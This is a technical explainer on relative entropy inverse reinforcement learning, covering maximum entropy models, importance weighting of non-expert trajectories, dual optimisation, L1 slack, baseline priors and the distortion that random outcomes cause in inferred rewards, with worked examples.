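# Inverse reinforcement learning by importance-weighting non-expert trajectories

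## Learning a reward from demonstrations and ordinary behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. A learner watches an agent, usually called the expert, perform a task well. The expert can be a person or a machine. The learner then infers a reward function, a numerical score for each thing the expert does, that would explain the expert's choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer specifies the reward and the learner searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible.

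Learning a reward from demonstrations is attractive because people often find it easier to show a skill than to specify a reward for it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of traffic, but that leaves out the gap it should keep from the cars ahead and behind. Each term added to the reward must also be tuned against the others. Economists face a similar problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) lists labour economists who infer what workers value from the jobs they accept, and health researchers who infer from physicians' treatment decisions how they trade risk against benefit.

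Many inverse reinforcement learning methods need a model of the environment or the freedom to experiment in it. In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) proposed a method that doesn't need a model. It takes a few recordings of the expert and a set of recordings of other, usually worse, behaviour. It then gives each recording in the second set more or less weight to estimate how the expert's behaviour differs from ordinary behaviour.

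### States, actions and feature counts

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities, called the dynamics, that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it. Many formulations also include a discount factor γ, slightly below one, which makes later rewards count for less.

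In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built a large example from the roads around Pittsburgh. The states were more than 300,000 road segments, the actions were transitions at intersections, and the trajectories were taxi trips. They summarised each trip with 22 numbers, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

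Those numbers are feature counts. A feature is a measurable property of a single step, φ(s, a), and its feature count f(τ) is the sum of its values along the trajectory, discounted if the problem has a discount factor. Most of the methods here assume that the reward is linear in the features, so each step has reward θ·φ(s, a), where θ contains one weight per feature. The reward of a trajectory is then θ·f(τ). If a driver's weights are −1 per mile and −2 per hard left turn, a five-mile route with three such turns has a reward of −11, whatever order the turns come in.

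### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The inverse problem is to recover θ from demonstrations, which are trajectories recorded from the expert. Ng and Russell set it out for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). On its own, the problem has no unique solution. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, and doubling all the weights does not change the best route.

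A less obvious source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number to every state and, at each step, adds the current state's number to the reward and subtracts the expected number of the next state. Over an episode these changes cancel on average, apart from a term fixed by the starting state, so the new reward ranks policies exactly as the old one did. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for an expert who acts with some randomness in one fixed environment, the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes at states and actions that the expert reaches with probability zero.

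Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) point out in *Reward Compatibility* that infinitely many rewards remain compatible with the demonstrations, however many are recorded. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can narrow the choice, but a fixed set of recordings from one environment doesn't include such variation. Because of this ambiguity, Arora and Doshi advise against judging a learned reward by its distance from the true one. They prefer to compute the best policy for the learned reward and measure how much true reward it earns, which is possible only in experiments where the true reward is known.

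### Matching the expert and assuming little else

If the true reward is linear in the trajectory's features, θ·f(τ), then any policy whose average feature counts equal the expert's earns the same average reward as the expert, whatever θ is. Abbeel and Ng used this result in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method matches the learner's feature counts to the expert's, so performing as well as the expert does not require identifying the true weights.

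But many patterns of behaviour share the same averages. If a driver makes one hard turn per trip on average, every trip might have exactly one, or half the trips might have none and the other half two. A learner that chose either pattern from the average alone would be adding a preference that the data do not contain.

Ziebart and colleagues resolved the choice with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957. The entropy of a distribution P over trajectories is −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), and it is largest when every trajectory is equally likely. Among all distributions whose average feature counts match the expert's, they take the one with the highest entropy, so that trajectories differ in probability only as far as the matching requires. When actions have certain outcomes, the solution has a simple form:

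P(τ | θ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ′)), summed over all possible trajectories τ′.

Z(θ) is the partition function, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Under this model, two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.72. The model therefore allows for an expert who sometimes takes a poor route, because poor routes are only less likely. The distribution is over trajectories, and the learner returns a single vector of weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) can therefore mislead when it describes the method as finding a distribution over reward functions.

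When outcomes are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply exp(θ·f(τ)) by the probability of the state transitions along τ. This approximates a distribution that is much harder to compute, and the approximation affects the inferred reward.

### Where the partition function enters

Finding θ amounts to making the demonstrations as probable as possible under the model. Write f̂ for the average feature counts of the demonstrations. Apart from terms that do not involve θ, the average log-probability of a demonstration is

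L(θ) = θ·f̂ − ln Z(θ).

The first term is easy. For the second, differentiating ln Z(θ) gives Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), which is the average feature count under the model itself. So the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

f̂ − Σ P(τ | θ) f(τ).

It is the expert's average counts minus the model's, and it vanishes when the two agree.

Suppose there are three routes with zero, one and two hard turns, and an expert averages half a hard turn per trip. At θ = 0 the routes are equally likely under the model, so the expected number of hard turns is one. The gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the weight on hard turns, θ, should fall. At θ = −0.69 the three exponentials are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so Z is 1.75 and the expected count is about 0.57, still slightly too high. The expected count matches the expert's average at θ ≈ −0.83.

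The sum is easy to do by hand for three routes, but the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon. Five actions over forty steps allow about 9 × 10²⁷ action sequences, before counting any random outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues use a two-pass recursion to avoid listing them. The backward pass starts from the end of the episode and computes, for each state, the part of the partition function that comes from all continuations out of that state. These quantities yield a probability for each action, which the forward pass uses to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying the visits by the features gives the expected feature counts.

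Both passes need the dynamics at every step to spread probability over the possible next states. The backward pass also resembles value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, and the learner must run it again each time θ changes. This is practical for a road map, because the map specifies the dynamics. But Boularias and colleagues studied a children's toy in which a player swings a ball on a string into a cup, and they judged that no model could describe its motion accurately. The learner could leave the dynamics unknown and find a good policy for each candidate reward by trial and error, but this is slow and the learner would have to repeat it at every update.

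### Averages from the wrong distribution

The hard term in the gradient is an average under a distribution that the learner cannot sample from. Importance sampling is the standard statistical tool for this. Suppose someone wants the proportion of heads for a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, but has only 100 flips of a fair coin, of which 52 came up heads. Each flip gets an importance weight, its probability under the biased coin divided by its probability under the fair one:

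- Heads: 52 flips, each with weight 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, for a total of 83.2.
- Tails: 48 flips, each with weight 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 19.2.
- Estimated proportion of heads under the biased coin: 83.2 / 100 = 0.832.

The true answer is 0.8, and the error comes from the two extra heads. Dividing by the total weight, 102.4, instead of the number of flips gives the self-normalised estimate, 0.8125. Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change this estimate, so one can compute it without knowing constants such as Z(θ). In inverse reinforcement learning, whole trajectories replace the flips, the recorded behaviour corresponds to the fair coin, and the model distribution corresponds to the biased coin.

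The same ratio of probabilities appears in relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution P departs from a reference distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(τ) ln [P(τ) / Q(τ)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the biased coin against the fair one, it is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. Swapping the coins gives about 0.22, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

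Maximising entropy is a special case of minimising relative entropy. If Q gives each of N trajectories the same probability, KL(P ‖ Q) equals ln N minus the entropy of P, so minimising the divergence maximises the entropy. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the link to random environments. They prove that the model Ziebart and colleagues offered as an approximation exactly solves a slightly different problem. In that problem, the model must match the expert's feature counts while staying as close as possible, in relative entropy, to a reference that contains the dynamics and no preference among actions. Boularias and colleagues also include a baseline policy in the reference, so their model departs as little as possible from a specified ordinary behaviour.

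### Two sets of recordings

In this setting, the learner has a small set of demonstrations, a fixed stock of non-expert trajectories, and no simulator in which to try out actions. Safety is often the reason it can't explore. Lazzati and colleagues mention that a learner exploring for itself might wreck a helicopter or injure people with a self-driving car. Some methods, such as guided cost learning, do collect new trajectories as they learn.

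Non-expert trajectories help because demonstrations show what the expert did but not what the expert avoided. If ten recorded taxi trips all use the interstate, the driver may like interstates, or there may be no other road. Recordings of ordinary drivers making the same journeys would show which is true.

The gradient's first term, f̂, comes from the demonstrations, but its second requires trajectories that the expert could have produced and did not. If a learner used the demonstrations for both terms and initially weighted each demonstration equally, the two terms would be identical at θ = 0 and the gradient would be zero. Because L(θ) is concave, a zero gradient marks its maximum, so the search would stop there and return a reward of zero everywhere, which does not distinguish the expert's behaviour from any other.

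The easiest way to get non-expert trajectories is to have a machine act at random. In one test, Boularias and colleagues had a simulated racing car choose its actions uniformly at random, and used those runs alongside ten demonstrations. Robotics laboratories also accumulate non-expert data in the course of other work. In *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025) list undirected play, failed or partial demonstrations and test runs of earlier policies, and note that much of this data is discarded even though it carries information about the dynamics. They aim to copy the expert's actions rather than infer a reward, but they also have far more non-expert recordings than expert ones.

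People can also supply the non-expert trajectories. In *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) recorded seven players, each against the same skilled opponent. Only one beat that opponent in competitive play, and the researchers used that player's rallies from the winning game as the demonstrations. The non-expert set contained games played by five novices and by a club player who lost, plus games in which both sides were only trying to keep the ball in play.

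## The optimisation problem and its solution

Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning starts with a baseline distribution Q, a guess about how the expert behaves made before seeing any demonstrations. A chosen baseline policy U and the dynamics together determine Q. The method then changes Q as little as possible while matching the expert's average feature counts, and this calculation gives the reward weights θ.

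### The constrained problem

Fix the horizon at H steps, and let P be any probability distribution over trajectories of that length. Boularias and colleagues choose P to minimise the relative entropy KL(P ‖ Q) subject to three conditions:

- |Σ P(τ) f_i(τ) − f̂_i| ≤ ε_i for every feature i,
- Σ P(τ) = 1,
- P(τ) ≥ 0 for every trajectory τ.

The condition on the features keeps each average count under P within a slack ε_i of the demonstrations' average f̂_i. The slack allows for sampling error, since f̂_i comes from a handful of demonstrations and probably differs a little from the expert's long-run average. The problem does not require the expert to be optimal. At least one distribution satisfies the conditions whenever the baseline could have produced the demonstrated trajectories, since putting equal probability on each demonstration matches f̂ exactly. Exactly one of the distributions that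 satisfy the conditions minimises the divergence, because KL(P ‖ Q) is strictly convex in P.

### Solving for P

The standard technique is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, which acts as a price for violating it. The absolute value hides two constraints per feature, because the average under P must not rise above f̂_i + ε_i or fall below f̂_i − ε_i. Give the upper limit a multiplier u_i ≥ 0 and the lower limit a multiplier v_i ≥ 0, and write E_P[f_i] for the average count under P. The Lagrangian, which combines the objective and the priced constraints, is

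L = KL(P ‖ Q) + Σ u_i (E_P[f_i] − f̂_i − ε_i) + Σ v_i (f̂_i − E_P[f_i] − ε_i) + η (Σ P(τ) − 1).

Now define θ_i = v_i − u_i. An average cannot sit at both ends of its interval at once, so at least one of u_i and v_i is zero at the solution, and their sum is |θ_i|. Collecting terms gives

L = KL(P ‖ Q) − Σ θ_i (E_P[f_i] − f̂_i) − Σ ε_i |θ_i| + η (Σ P(τ) − 1).

So θ_i is positive if P would otherwise contain too little of the feature and negative if it would contain too much. If the slack already covers the gap, θ_i is zero.

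Differentiating with respect to the probability of a single trajectory and setting the result to zero gives

ln [P(τ) / Q(τ)] + 1 − θ·f(τ) + η = 0,

and therefore

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) exp(−η − 1).

The last factor is the same for every trajectory. Since the probabilities must sum to one, it has to equal 1/Z(θ):

P(τ | θ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)).

The condition P(τ) ≥ 0 holds automatically, because an exponential is never negative. A trajectory with probability zero under the baseline also has probability zero under P, however large its reward.

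Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) had already derived the same kind of exponential reweighting in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. Their method maximises expected reward while keeping the policy's distribution over states and actions within a fixed relative entropy of the observed data. They added this limit because a learner that only maximises reward will abandon any state in which it has so far tried only bad actions. Their solution multiplies the data distribution by the exponential of a scaled score, which is the immediate reward plus the expected change in future reward. Boularias and colleagues don't know the reward, so they minimise the relative entropy and constrain the feature counts instead. The reward weights are the multipliers on those constraints.

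### The dual problem

The solution still contains the unknown θ. To find it, substitute P back into the Lagrangian. Since ln [P(τ) / Q(τ)] = θ·f(τ) − ln Z(θ), the relative entropy equals θ·E_P[f] − ln Z(θ). The terms in E_P[f] cancel, which leaves the dual function

g(θ) = θ·f̂ − ln Z(θ) − Σ ε_i |θ_i|.

Maximising g over θ solves the original problem. This replaces a search over the probabilities of a very large number of trajectories with a search over one number per feature. The step relies on a duality theorem that Dudík and Schapire (2006) proved in *Maximum Entropy Distribution Estimation with Generalized Regularization* for the general task of estimating a distribution from a few samples and a default guess. By this theorem, the minimum of the constrained problem equals the maximum of the dual, and weights approaching the dual maximum give distributions approaching the constrained minimum.

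The term θ·f̂ is the average reward of the demonstrations, so it favours weights that reward what the expert did often. The term ln Z(θ) grows when the baseline's behaviour earns a high reward. Rewarding something that every trajectory contains equally gains nothing, because θ·f̂ and ln Z(θ) rise by the same amount. The term Σ ε_i |θ_i| penalises every non-zero weight. Without this penalty, g would equal the average log-probability of the demonstrations plus a constant independent of θ, so maximising g would be ordinary maximum likelihood.

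The function g is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. g is concave because ln Z(θ) and |θ_i| are both convex and enter it with a minus sign. The function ln Z(θ) is convex because its second derivatives are the variances and covariances of the feature counts under P.

To climb g, the learner needs its slope with respect to each weight:

f̂_i − E_P[f_i] − α_i ε_i, where α_i is 1 if θ_i is positive and −1 if it is negative.

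At θ_i = 0 the absolute value has a corner, so it has no single slope there and any α_i between −1 and 1 is valid. This is why the expression is called a subgradient. Boularias and colleagues use α_i = 1 at the corner. With this choice, a weight whose best value is zero will tend to hover around zero instead of settling on it. As in the maximum entropy method, E_P[f_i] is the hard part to compute, and the non-expert trajectories will be used to estimate it.

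### An example with two actions

In a simple example, an agent chooses action A or action B at each of H steps. The only feature is the number of A's, and the baseline policy picks each action with probability one half. Every trajectory then has Q(τ) = 1/2^H, and a trajectory with m A's has reward θm.

At each step, A contributes ½ exp(θ) to the partition function and B contributes ½, so over H steps

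Z(θ) = ((1 + exp θ) / 2)^H.

Dividing by Z(θ) gives P(τ | θ) = exp(θm) / (1 + exp θ)^H. This is the distribution of an agent that picks A independently at every step with probability exp(θ) / (1 + exp θ). If the expert picks A with probability p, and the slack is zero, matching the average count means setting that probability equal to p:

θ = ln (p / (1 − p)).

For p = 0.75, θ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and Z = 2^H, which is 1,024 for ten steps. The trajectory with ten A's has baseline probability 1/1,024 and an exponential factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049, so its probability under P is 59,049 / 1,024² ≈ 0.056, which equals 0.75¹⁰. The dual value is 7.5 × 1.0986 − ln 1,024 ≈ 1.31. The relative entropy, computed directly, is 10 × (0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5) ≈ 1.31, so the two problems have the same value.

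### Why the slack becomes a penalty

If the expert's true averages may lie anywhere within ε_i of f̂_i, the demonstrations' reward θ·f̂ could be too high by as much as Σ ε_i |θ_i|. The penalty in the dual subtracts this amount, leaving the lowest reward that the slack allows. A sum of absolute values like this is called an L1 penalty.

The form of the penalty depends on the shape of the allowed region. Separate limits on each feature make the region a box, which gives an L1 penalty. Dudík and Schapire show that a round region gives a penalty proportional to the length of the weight vector. They also show that, in Bayesian terms, the L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior on the weights, which has a sharp peak at zero.

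In the two-action example with ten steps and p = 0.75, the demonstrations average 7.5 A's and the baseline averages 5. Slack lets P stop short of the demonstrated average:

| Slack ε | Average number of A's under P | θ | Penalty ε\|θ\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 or more | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the slack reaches the full gap of 2.5, the baseline satisfies the constraint and the weight is exactly zero. With many features, an L1 penalty typically sets a good number of weights to zero in this way. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, point out that these weights stay at zero under small changes in the data or the slack.

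Slack also prevents infinite weights. If every demonstration consists of ten A's, no finite θ makes the average number of A's under P equal to 10, so maximum likelihood would increase θ without limit. With a slack of 0.5, the average only has to reach 9.5, which gives θ = ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

This matters most when there are many features and few demonstrations. Dudík and colleagues mapped the ranges of bird species, often from a hundred sightings or fewer. Their features marked whether temperature and other variables exceeded each possible threshold. Matching all those features exactly would have restricted a species to the values recorded at its sightings. Boularias and colleagues had 290 features and ten demonstrations in the ball-in-a-cup task.

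For features between 0 and 1, Dudík and colleagues prove a bound on how much the L1 method's expected log loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new samples, can exceed that of the best model of the same exponential form. The bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features. At 95% confidence, going from 10 features to 290 raises it by about a quarter if the added features are irrelevant. In that case, the corresponding bound for a penalty on the length of the weight vector grows with the square root of the number of features, so it would become about five times as large.

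### How large the slack should be

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Suppose there are n independent demonstrations, and the count of feature i can vary over a range of width R_i. The probability that f̂_i misses the expert's true average by more than ε_i is then at most 2 exp(−2nε_i² / R_i²). For all d features to be within their slack with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to allow each one a failure probability of δ/d. Solving for ε_i gives the standard form:

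ε_i = R_i √(ln(2d/δ) / (2n)).

If the feature's value at a single step ranges from φ_min to φ_max, then R_i = (φ_max − φ_min)(1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ), or H(φ_max − φ_min) without discounting.

Boularias and colleagues print −ln(1 − δ) in their formula where the standard form has ln(2d/δ). The printed formula fits their first description of δ, as a confidence probability, but not their later one, as an upper bound on the probability of a large error. Under the later description, a smaller δ is a stricter guarantee and should need a wider interval. With ten demonstrations and a range of 10, however, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 shrinks the printed slack from 0.51 to 0.22, while the standard slack grows from 4.3 to 5.1. Entering 0.05 into the printed formula therefore gives a light penalty and a guarantee far weaker than 95%. The printed formula also sums the discount over H + 1 steps instead of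 H, which makes little difference.

The standard form is very cautious. In the two-action example, the slack of 4.3 exceeds the gap of 2.5, so ten demonstrations would give a reward of zero. If the average stayed at 7.5, it would take 30 demonstrations for the weight to rise above zero. The slack is this large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for counts that range from 0 to 10, whereas an expert who chooses independently at each step produces counts with a standard deviation of only 1.4.

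Dudík and colleagues suggest a more practical rule for their own problem, which makes each feature's slack proportional to its standard deviation in the samples divided by √n. All features share one tuning constant, and the drawback is that someone has to choose it. With a constant of 1, the slack here would be about 0.43 and θ about 0.88.

### What the bound on the return covers

Boularias and colleagues state that the expected return of the policy extracted from P differs from the expert's by at most Σ ε_i |θ_i|, where the θ_i are the reward weights. This follows because the difference in return is θ·(f̂ − E_P[f]), and the i-th component of f̂ − E_P[f] is at most ε_i in absolute value.

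This bound compares P with the demonstrations. For a comparison with the expert's long-run average, the bound doubles to 2 Σ ε_i |θ_i|, because P may be ε_i away from f̂_i and f̂_i may be ε_i away from that average. The doubled bound holds with probability 1 − δ if the slack comes from the standard form. It also assumes that some policy can reproduce P. This assumption can fail when outcomes are random, because weighting trajectories by reward also changes the transition probabilities.

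The bound depends on which reward weights are used. With the learned weights, it is an equality, because every feature with a non-zero weight is at the limit of its slack. The return under P is then exactly Σ ε_i |θ_i| below the demonstrations' return. But this is the loss under the learned reward, which the slack has shrunk. In the two-action example with a slack of 2.5, the learned weight is zero, so the bound is also zero, yet if the true reward were 1.10 per A, P would lose about 2.75 per trajectory. Guaranteeing true performance requires the true weights, which are unknown, but the bound is still useful if one can say in advance how large they could be.

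### The baseline as a prior

Rearranging the solution shows what the learned reward measures:

θ·f(τ) = ln [P(τ) / Q(τ)] + ln Z(θ).

Up to an additive constant, a trajectory's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under the baseline Q. Dudík and Schapire describe their equivalent of Q as the distribution one would choose without any samples. Q acts as a prior, so the reward only has to account for how the expert departs from it.

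Changing the prior therefore changes the reward, even when the expert's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the baseline in the two-action example picks A with probability b instead of one half. The same steps give

θ = ln (p / (1 − p)) − ln (b / (1 − b)).

For an expert who picks A three-quarters of the time, with no slack, the results are:

| Baseline probability of A | Learned θ | Behaviour that maximises the learned reward |
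|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.20 | always A |
| 0.50 | 1.10 | always A |
| 0.75 | 0 | anything |
| 0.90 | −1.10 | always B |

P is the same distribution in all four rows and picks A with probability 0.75. When the baseline picks A with probability 0.9, the expert chooses A less often than the baseline does, so A earns a negative reward. A planner that maximised this reward alone would always choose B. Similarly, a driving reward learned with competent drivers as the baseline may not reward staying on the road, because those drivers already do so.

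Keeping the baseline with the reward fixes this problem. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) note in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that a learner can account for a different prior by adding the prior's logarithm as an extra feature, with a weight that is either fixed at 1 or learned. In the last row of the table, the combined scores are ln 0.9 − 1.10 ≈ −1.20 for A and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for B. Exponentiating them gives 0.3 and 0.1, so A again has probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

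In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same construction to one action at a time. In their model, the expert's policy is a reference policy multiplied by the exponential of a scaled measure of how good each action is in the long run. They subtract the reference policy's contribution before estimating that measure, and suggest a simple reference such as a uniform or Gaussian distribution.

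A uniform baseline gives the reward that is easiest to interpret by itself, because it treats every regularity in the expert's behaviour as a preference. With a baseline closer to ordinary behaviour, the reward has less to explain, but it is meaningful only as a correction to that behaviour. The baseline policy can differ from the one that produced the non-expert trajectories, so it can be chosen separately from the data collection method.

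### Maximum entropy as the uniform case

The baseline distribution factors as Q(τ) = D(τ)U(τ), where D(τ) is the probability of the starting state and the transitions along τ, and U(τ) is the probability that the baseline policy takes the actions in τ. In Snoswell and colleagues' derivation of the maximum entropy method, the reference is D(τ) alone.

If K actions are available in every state, a uniform baseline has U(τ) = 1/K^H for every trajectory of H steps. The relative entropy solution is then

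P(τ | θ) = D(τ) K^(−H) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Σ D(τ′) K^(−H) exp(θ·f(τ′)).

The factor K^(−H) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels, leaving the maximum entropy model. With the same slack, the two methods learn the same weights.

The cancellation fails when trajectories differ in length. With two actions, a uniform baseline gives a particular sequence of five actions probability 1/32 and a particular sequence of ten actions probability 1/1,024. The maximum entropy model leaves out this factor, so it favours longer trajectories than the uniform-baseline model does, as if each step added ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the reward. Without discounting or a penalty on the weights, a feature that equals 1 at every step can make up the difference through a shift of ln 2 in its weight. When all trajectories have the same length, that feature has no effect and the data cannot determine its weight.

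Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) had noticed the uniform assumption earlier, in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*. They studied agents that can change how a system moves, but incur a penalty equal to the relative entropy between the new motion and the system's passive dynamics, which is its motion without control. Trajectories under optimal control then follow the same exponential form, with the passive dynamics as the baseline. They found that the maximum entropy formula for deterministic outcomes is the special case in which the passive dynamics are uniform. Their comparison therefore treats the movements between states as uniform, while Snoswell and colleagues keep the real transition probabilities in the reference distribution and treat only the actions as uniform.

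Dvijotham and Todorov considered the uniform assumption a particular problem for physical systems, where a good controller often uses motion that would happen anyway, such as a leg swinging under its own weight. *Learning to Optimize via Wasserstein Deep Inverse Optimal Control* (2018) objects similarly to using it in models of when people act online, because their ordinary activity follows random processes far more complicated than a uniform distribution. In both settings, with a uniform baseline, the reward would have to account for regularities that the expert did not choose.

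## How chance outcomes distort the inferred reward

The relative entropy method minimises over all distributions on trajectories, including some that no policy could produce because an agent can't control random outcomes. The model distribution P doesn't distinguish these outcomes from the agent's actions, so the method can attribute good luck to the expert's choices.

### How the transition probabilities change

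The relative entropy between P and the baseline distribution Q is a sum of terms. One measures how far the action probabilities under P depart from the baseline policy, and another measures how far the transition probabilities depart from the true dynamics. Both count equally, so the minimisation alters the dynamics whenever doing so matches the expert's feature counts with a smaller relative entropy. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the same problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent can, in effect, control the dynamics as well as its actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics.

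Write T(s′ | s, a) for the true probability of moving to s′. Let β(s′) be the average, under the baseline, of the exponential of the reward still to come from s′. Multiplying Q by exp(θ·f) then gives the transition probabilities

P(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a) β(s′) / Σ T(x | s, a) β(x), summed over all possible next states x.

If every possible next state has the same β, nothing changes. Otherwise the better next states become more likely than they really are.

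### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. The safe action yields a feature count of 1. The risky action yields 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its average is only 0.4. With θ = 1 and a baseline that picks each action half the time, the model distribution is:

| Trajectory | Probability under Q | exp(θ·f) | Product | Probability under P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
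| Safe | 0.50 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| Risky, wins | 0.05 | 54.60 | 2.73 | 0.60 |
| Risky, loses | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Under P, the agent takes the risky action about 70% of the time and wins about 86% of those gambles. The change in the odds of winning accounts for 93% of the relative entropy between P and Q, and the change in the agent's choice of action accounts for only 7%.

The average feature count under P is 2.7, but no policy can average more than 1. An agent that copied P's action probabilities would gamble 70% of the time, win a tenth of those gambles and average a feature count of 0.58. Snoswell and colleagues interpret the exponential distribution as a policy that can vary from step to step, but no policy reproduces it when outcomes are random.

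*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can take a long, certain route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The exponential model in effect lets the agent choose the good outcome by giving up ln 2 of reward, about 0.69, which is the negative logarithm of that outcome's probability. The shortcut is therefore worth about 0.31, and making the bad state worse barely changes this. If the discount factor is small enough, the model favours the shortcut, even though the long route always has the higher expected return.

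### What happens to the weights

In practice the learner infers θ from the behaviour. Suppose the expert always takes the safe action, so the feature count in the demonstrations averages exactly 1. The relative entropy model matches that average at θ ≈ 0.27. At this weight, the agent under P still gambles 48% of the time but wins a quarter of its gambles, so both actions average 1. The feature counts match even though the behaviour differs, and the weight is too small to explain why the expert never gambles.

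Chance outcomes that the expert can't influence can still distort the inferred reward weights. For example, an episode might have two unrelated choices. The expert can gain one unit of feature A or nothing in the first, and one unit of feature B or nothing in the second. A fair coin then adds or subtracts one unit of B, regardless of the second choice. If the expert's true weights are both 1, and it picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, it takes each available unit 73% of the time.

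With a uniform baseline and unlimited demonstrations, the relative entropy method recovers a weight of 1 for A but only about 0.19 for B. Raising B's weight also makes the coin land favourably more often under P, so a small weight is enough to match the expert's average. A planner using these weights would choose one unit of A over two units of B, the opposite of the expert's preference.

### The approximation in the 2008 model

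The distortion originates in the maximum entropy model for random environments. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues first defined a distribution in which the result of every possible action is drawn at random in advance. Once those results are fixed, the environment is deterministic and the ordinary maximum entropy formula applies. The full model averages over all possible sets of results. To get an approximation that was practical to compute, they assumed that random transitions have little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every set of results.

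The gamble badly violates the second assumption. The partition function is 57.3 if the risky action will win and 3.7 if it will lose. Under the full model, the agent gambles about 34% of the time, compared with 70% in the simplified version. But it still wins 28% of its gambles, because it in effect knows the result before choosing.

Boularias and colleagues note in their 2011 paper that the 2008 distribution approximated a more complex one. They say this only about the earlier model, but it applies equally to their own when the baseline is uniform and the horizon is fixed. Although the exponential form solves their minimisation exactly, it only approximates the behaviour of an agent who cannot control chance.

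### The causal entropy correction

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) starts from the fact that future states cannot influence earlier actions. It defines causal entropy as the sum, over steps, of the uncertainty in each action given only the states and earlier actions revealed by that step. Its method takes the dynamics as given and finds the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature counts.

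The solution assigns a value W(s, a) to each action and V(s) to each state, working backwards from the end of the episode:

W(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(W(s, a)), summed over the available actions.

The policy picks action a with probability exp(W(s, a) − V(s)). At the last step there is no next state, so W is the immediate reward. The important change is that the first equation takes an ordinary average over next states. The relative entropy model instead exponentiates the future values, averages them and takes the logarithm, so a rare but very good outcome can dominate the result.

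In the example, the relative entropy model values the risky action at ln(0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9) ≈ 1.85, compared with 1 for the safe action. The causal model values it at 0.4 and picks it about 35% of the time. The gap between the models widens as the reward weight grows:

| θ | Risky action, relative entropy model | Implied chance of winning | Risky action, causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.7% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
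| 0.5 | 49.9% | 45.1% | 42.6% |
| 1 | 70.1% | 85.8% | 35.4% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 99.7% | 23.1% |

An agent with a stronger preference for the feature should gamble less, because gambling yields less of the feature on average. In the relative entropy model, a strong enough preference instead makes the agent gamble nearly all the time.

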